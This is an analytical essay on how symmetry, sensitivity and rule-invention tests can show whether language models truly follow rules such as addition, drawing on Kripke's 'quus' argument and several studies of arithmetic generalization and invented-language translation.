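The range of inputs tested matters just as much. GPT-4.1 got both wordings of Jiang and Zhai's problems right 97 percent of the time with four people in the line, and 57 percent with 1,024. GPT-5.4 at high effort was almost perfectly consistent up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, its answers to the two wordings agreed only 67 percent of the time, though that test also presented the problems differently.

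The failures that Yan and colleagues found did not limit what later models could do in mathematics. To predict a limit, one would have needed to know the cause of the failures and have evidence that it would persist despite new training and longer reasoning.

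## What a passed test supports

A passed test is evidence for a rule only to the extent that a model without the rule would have failed. If a model gives matching answers to 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, and to every other swapped pair, it doesn't have a table that is missing one order of some pairs. But it could have passed in at least four other ways without being able to add.

### Answers that never change

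A model that outputs 85 for every sum passes every swap test, because its output never changes and so M(gx) = M(x) for any transformation g. Most constant models fail tests in which the answer should change in a known way. However, swapping the numbers in a subtraction should reverse the sign of the answer, and a model that always outputs 0 passes that test.

Real models are rarely so crude, but they may ignore the part of a question that matters. To catch this, a tester needs a sensitivity test, which changes the input in a way that should change the answer. Adding 1 to one of the numbers in a sum should raise the total by 1. The verdict on Carol for forgetting to drive Dan to the airport should change if he had told her he would take the train.

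The relevant and irrelevant edits should look alike. The tester could add "Dan had told her that he would take the train" to one version and "Dan had told her that he would take a suitcase" to another, so that a model reacting only to the amount of new text would treat them the same way. The tester needs the results for both kinds of edit. A model that changes 5 percent of its verdicts after irrelevant edits and 6 percent after decisive ones is barely responding to the facts, so the 5 percent is not evidence of good judgment.

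In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) give some reason to suspect this of current models. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth. A language model then assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It put 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and every model scored above 0.90 on a measure of consistency across the dilemmas.

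The measurements by Kasat and colleagues don't show that the responses are "logically indistinguishable", as they claim. A stage describes only the kind of reason a model gives, so responses at the same stage can differ in their verdicts and arguments. An appeal to a patient's right to the truth and an appeal to the equal value of six lives could both count as stage 5, and a moral philosopher might well argue from principles in all six cases. The dilemmas also weren't matched pairs that differed in one decisive fact, so nothing in the study determines which answers should have changed. Some models chose actions that fitted a lower stage than their stated reasons, so a sensitivity test should measure verdicts as well as reasoning.

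### Tables that ignore the order

A table that stores both orders of every sum passes a swap test if its entries are right. A system that sorts the two numbers before looking up their sum, like the memory that Butterworth and colleagues propose for single-digit sums, always passes, even when its answers are wrong. For the numbers from 0 to 99, it needs 5,050 entries instead of 10,000. Sorting is a general procedure, so this system has a rule about order, but it has no rule for adding.

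To find errors in a sorted table, the tester needs a symmetry that links different entries, such as adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other. This turns 47 + 38 into 48 + 37, which has a separate entry. It also works for sums such as 47 + 47, where swapping the numbers changes nothing. To detect a table without errors, the tester has to ask about numbers the table doesn't contain.

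### Learning the symmetry without the sums

Training can produce this kind of table. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on sums of six numbers in clock arithmetic. They also invented an operator, ⊕, that gives each combination of six numbers a random answer, which stays the same when the numbers are reordered. These answers can't be calculated, so a model can learn the answer only for a combination it has seen.

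Every test combination had appeared in training in at least one other order. With enough training data, the model got more than 99 percent of the new orders right, for ⊕ as well as for ordinary addition. It also learned operators for which order matters, such as one that returns the last number, so it hadn't learned to ignore order everywhere.

For ⊕, the model must have learned a table and the fact that order doesn't matter. The table can be small, because the six nonzero numbers on a seven-hour clock form 46,656 sequences of length six but only 462 combinations if order is ignored. A tester who saw only the swap results could not tell this model from one that calculates.

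Accuracy on addition was no higher than on ⊕, and Chang and colleagues infer that the model wasn't calculating sums either. That is plausible, but they also suggest that language models can't learn to calculate unless the input specifies the numerical values, which seems too strong. The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied learned addition on a 59-hour clock from symbols without those values. The model in the experiment also didn't need to calculate, because it had seen every test question in a different order during training. A better test would use combinations that didn't appear in training in any order. A model could only guess at these for ⊕, so higher accuracy on addition would show that it had learned more than the symmetry.

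Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) ran a similar test in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. A kernel machine answers a question by comparing it with the training cases, and theirs also learns what should count as similar. They gave it features that encoded only the swap, then trained it on a random half of the sums on a 29-hour clock. It got only the training sums and their swapped versions right.

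This machine got a + b and b + a either both right or both wrong. Its accuracy was about three-quarters, because it got a sum right whenever either order had been in the training half. A model with that accuracy and independent errors would get exactly one answer right in 37.5 percent of pairs. So a system can have far fewer violations than independent errors would produce, even if it has learned only that order doesn't matter, not how to add.

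The swap features came from an earlier run with perfectly symmetric training data. In one such experiment, Tomàs and colleagues trained a machine on every sum on a 61-hour clock except the doubles, such as 7 + 7. It got none of the doubles right. When they also removed one randomly chosen sum from the training data but kept its mirror image, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98 percent. Removing sums together with their mirror images didn't help. Another version of the machine needed about 200 random removals to reach 91 percent, and neural networks may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that giving a learner every example in both orders can teach it only the swap.

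### Training on the test's own transformations

A model may also pass because its developers trained it on reordered or reworded questions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, for example, reduced order effects in moral judgment without reducing their model's tendency to side with the narrator.

Such training is fine if consistency is the goal, but it makes the pass weaker evidence of how the model finds its answers. A tester can check for its effect by adding a transformation that the developers are unlikely to have used and that makes the question no harder. If the model is much less consistent under the new transformation than under the familiar one, the training probably explains part of the original pass.

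### Addition and quus

Suppose a model has passed for none of these reasons. It has still answered only a finite number of questions, and a famous argument by Saul Kripke shows how little that settles. Kripke defines a function called "quus" by

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In Kripke's example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done before fits both functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the skeptic's argument challenges the idea that there are facts about what words mean. Kripke presents it as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein and doesn't endorse it, according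 to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

Quus is commutative. Whether both numbers are less than 57 doesn't depend on their order, so 68 quus 57 and 57 quus 68 are both 5. A system that computed quus would therefore pass a swap test on every pair of numbers, including the pairs where its answer is wrong.

A tester needs to know whether a model's answers so far are a good guide to its answers on other sums, not what the model "means" by the plus sign. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to this question by treating a model's training data as the finite history and asking what happens beyond it. They trained small models to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of sums the models got right.

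| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Lucie-7B would have done very well on a swap test at the lengths it was trained on. Its accuracy there was 98.6 percent, so if its errors were independent, it would have gotten exactly one answer right in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. But it got most sums wrong when the numbers were only one or two digits longer.

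Barman and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models had learned regularities tied to the training range instead of the rule. But the model in the last row of the table received a marker for each digit's position, which helps it line up the columns but not carry, and its accuracy on the longest sums rose from zero to 34 percent. Part of the original failure may therefore have come from misaligned digits, which could make a model fail even if it had learned to carry. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test how a model represents numerals as well as whether it can add them.

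They also gave models a rule for addition in the prompt and asked them to write down the state of the calculation after each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. It must have reached the other 66 right answers in some other way. Right answers, and therefore consistent ones, are thus poor evidence that a model is using the rule it was given. The result doesn't show that Qwen3-32B had no rule, since it may well have used a general method of its own and been careless about the steps it wrote down.

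### Can anything rule out a quus?

One reply to Kripke is that people's dispositions settle what they mean. On this view, someone who would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57 means addition, even if nobody has asked yet. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that nobody is disposed to give any answer to a sum too long to read in a lifetime. Barman and colleagues ask how we would know that a disposition is for plus rather than quus.

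A tester is trying to answer that very question, so the appeal to dispositions doesn't solve the problem. But a model's dispositions are unusually easy to examine, because its weights stay fixed and anyone can ask it for 68 + 57. Each new range of numbers that it handles well moves the point at which its answers could diverge from addition, as quus does.

Kripke's own solution, on behalf of Wittgenstein, relies on shared practice. The right answer is 125 because other speakers would correct anyone who said 5. *Machines of Meaning* (2024), which discusses language models, similarly argues that the norms of language come from its social function and that rules are models of regularities in what people do. Testers can use shared practice to decide which answer to mark as correct. But as Barman and colleagues point out, they can't use it to determine what ability produces the answer, and a benchmark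 is only a fixed record of past judgments.

The most useful reply for testers appeals to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit its examples equally well. Quus needs everything that addition needs plus a check for 57, so a learner that prefers simple procedures should choose addition. Barman and colleagues answer that someone still has to explain where the right bias comes from. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find the right one. Their objection is fair, but an experiment can test whether a given learner has the right bias.

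He and Wu (2027) did such an experiment for *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, using a purpose-built network, not a language model. They argue that a learner that reads its position in the input, or a count of its steps, could always have learned a quus, because longer inputs produce positions and counts absent from training. Their network has a memory that grows with the input, but the part that learns receives no information about its position in that memory. It receives only whether the current place matches an earlier one and what it recorded there. A procedure that relies only on such matches soon runs out of new situations. For binary addition, problems of up to nine symbols contain them all.

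When He and Wu trained the network on problems of up to ten symbols, it nevertheless learned a quus, a function that matched addition on the training lengths but departed from it on longer problems, more often in the higher digits. They explain that the learning part had enough spare capacity to fit short problems without learning addition. Training on up to twenty symbols nearly removed the error. The networks then added at least 99.2 percent of pairs of hundred-bit numbers correctly and scored between 97.5 and 99.1 percent on problems of 41 to 500 symbols.

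This doesn't refute the skeptic, who can always suppose that the learner follows a quus-like rule that departs from the real one only at a million symbols. But it shows that the room for such a rule depends on the learner and the range of its training, both of which can be studied. Language models use information about position, so by He and Wu's argument some room always remains.

He and Wu also found a symmetry test on short problems that predicted failures on long ones. They gave some of the networks a count of their steps, then shifted the count by up to 460 without changing the problem or its right answer. Networks that reversed or duplicated strings, or worked with a stack, changed at most 0.05 percent of their answers, and they made no errors on inputs of 500 symbols. Networks that did clock arithmetic changed between 33 and 55 percent of their answers, and their accuracy at 500 symbols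 fell to between 29 and 67 percent. Outside testers can't usually shift a counter inside a language model, but they can put irrelevant text before a sum so that the sum starts at a later position.

### Making a pass stronger

A second symmetry adds most when the mechanisms that could pass the first would fail it. Ten kinds of paraphrase may be worth little more than one, while two well-chosen symmetries can go a long way. For whole numbers from 0 up, suppose that a system satisfies

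f(a, b) = f(b, a) and f(a + 1, b) = f(a, b) + 1

for all a and b, and that it gets 0 + 0 right. Then it must give the right answer to every sum. Starting from 0 + 0 = 0 and adding 1 to the first number 47 times gives 47 + 0 = 47. Swapping gives 0 + 47 = 47, and adding 1 to the first number 38 times gives 38 + 47 = 85. The same steps lead to any other sum.

The add-one test also exposes quus, but only if the tester asks about numbers of 57 or more. Going from 56 quus 1 to 57 quus 1 changes the answer from 57 to 5, and going from 60 quus 1 to 61 quus 1 leaves it at 5 when it should rise. No one can check the two equations for every a and b, so the range of numbers tested matters as much as the choice of symmetry. Yan and colleagues drew numbers from below 2^64, so almost every sum would have exposed Kripke's quus, but none would have exposed a version that differed from addition only for numbers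 of 2^64 or more.

Practice is a less likely explanation for a pass if the tester chooses the transformation after training, for instance by drawing a random code for the digits just before the test. Letter sums are harder than digit sums, which makes failures hard to interpret but successes more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers in letters are evidence that it can apply a procedure to symbols it has rarely or never added, which its score in digits could not show. But it may have translated the letters back into digits, in which case the result shows that it can decode but is not new evidence about how it adds. Inspecting the model's mechanism could help to tell which it did.

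### Rules invented for the test

The tester can also invent the rule, so that the model can't have stored its cases. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without reasoning. The prompts explained the rules but gave no examples of correct output. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search everything the models had trained on, but the models probably weren't recalling stored answers.

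One set of tasks included a good sensitivity test. Two prompts contained the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English, but one asked for an ordinary English story and the other for a story in a new language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs in the English story and 57 percent in the invented language, so the list's presence in the prompt doesn't by itself explain why GPT-4o used them. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

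The translation tasks were harder and had answer keys. One described two systems of verb endings. The first marked past, present and future with "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz", and the second marked them with "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw". A model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. Models also had to apply rules for vocabulary, word order and family relationships, about 15 constraints in all. Every model came closer to the key than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly.

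Performance fell sharply on a translation into digits and punctuation marks, where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Like the drop from digits to letters in arithmetic, this one could come from dependence on familiar symbols or from added difficulty.

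Zimmerman and colleagues claim that models can follow such rules, not that they do so consistently. The exact translations support that claim well, because a table of whole sentences could not have supplied them. The models may still have combined many smaller operations they already knew, such as replacing words and changing their order. The 50 outputs for each rule came from slightly different wordings of the same task, so they don't show whether a model that translated one passage correctly would do the same with another passage in the same language.

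A symmetry test could help answer that. The tester could keep the language and change the passage, or swap the three verb endings around again and check that only the endings in the translation change. Drawing new endings and new sentences for each trial would make it very unlikely that the model had already seen any of the answers.
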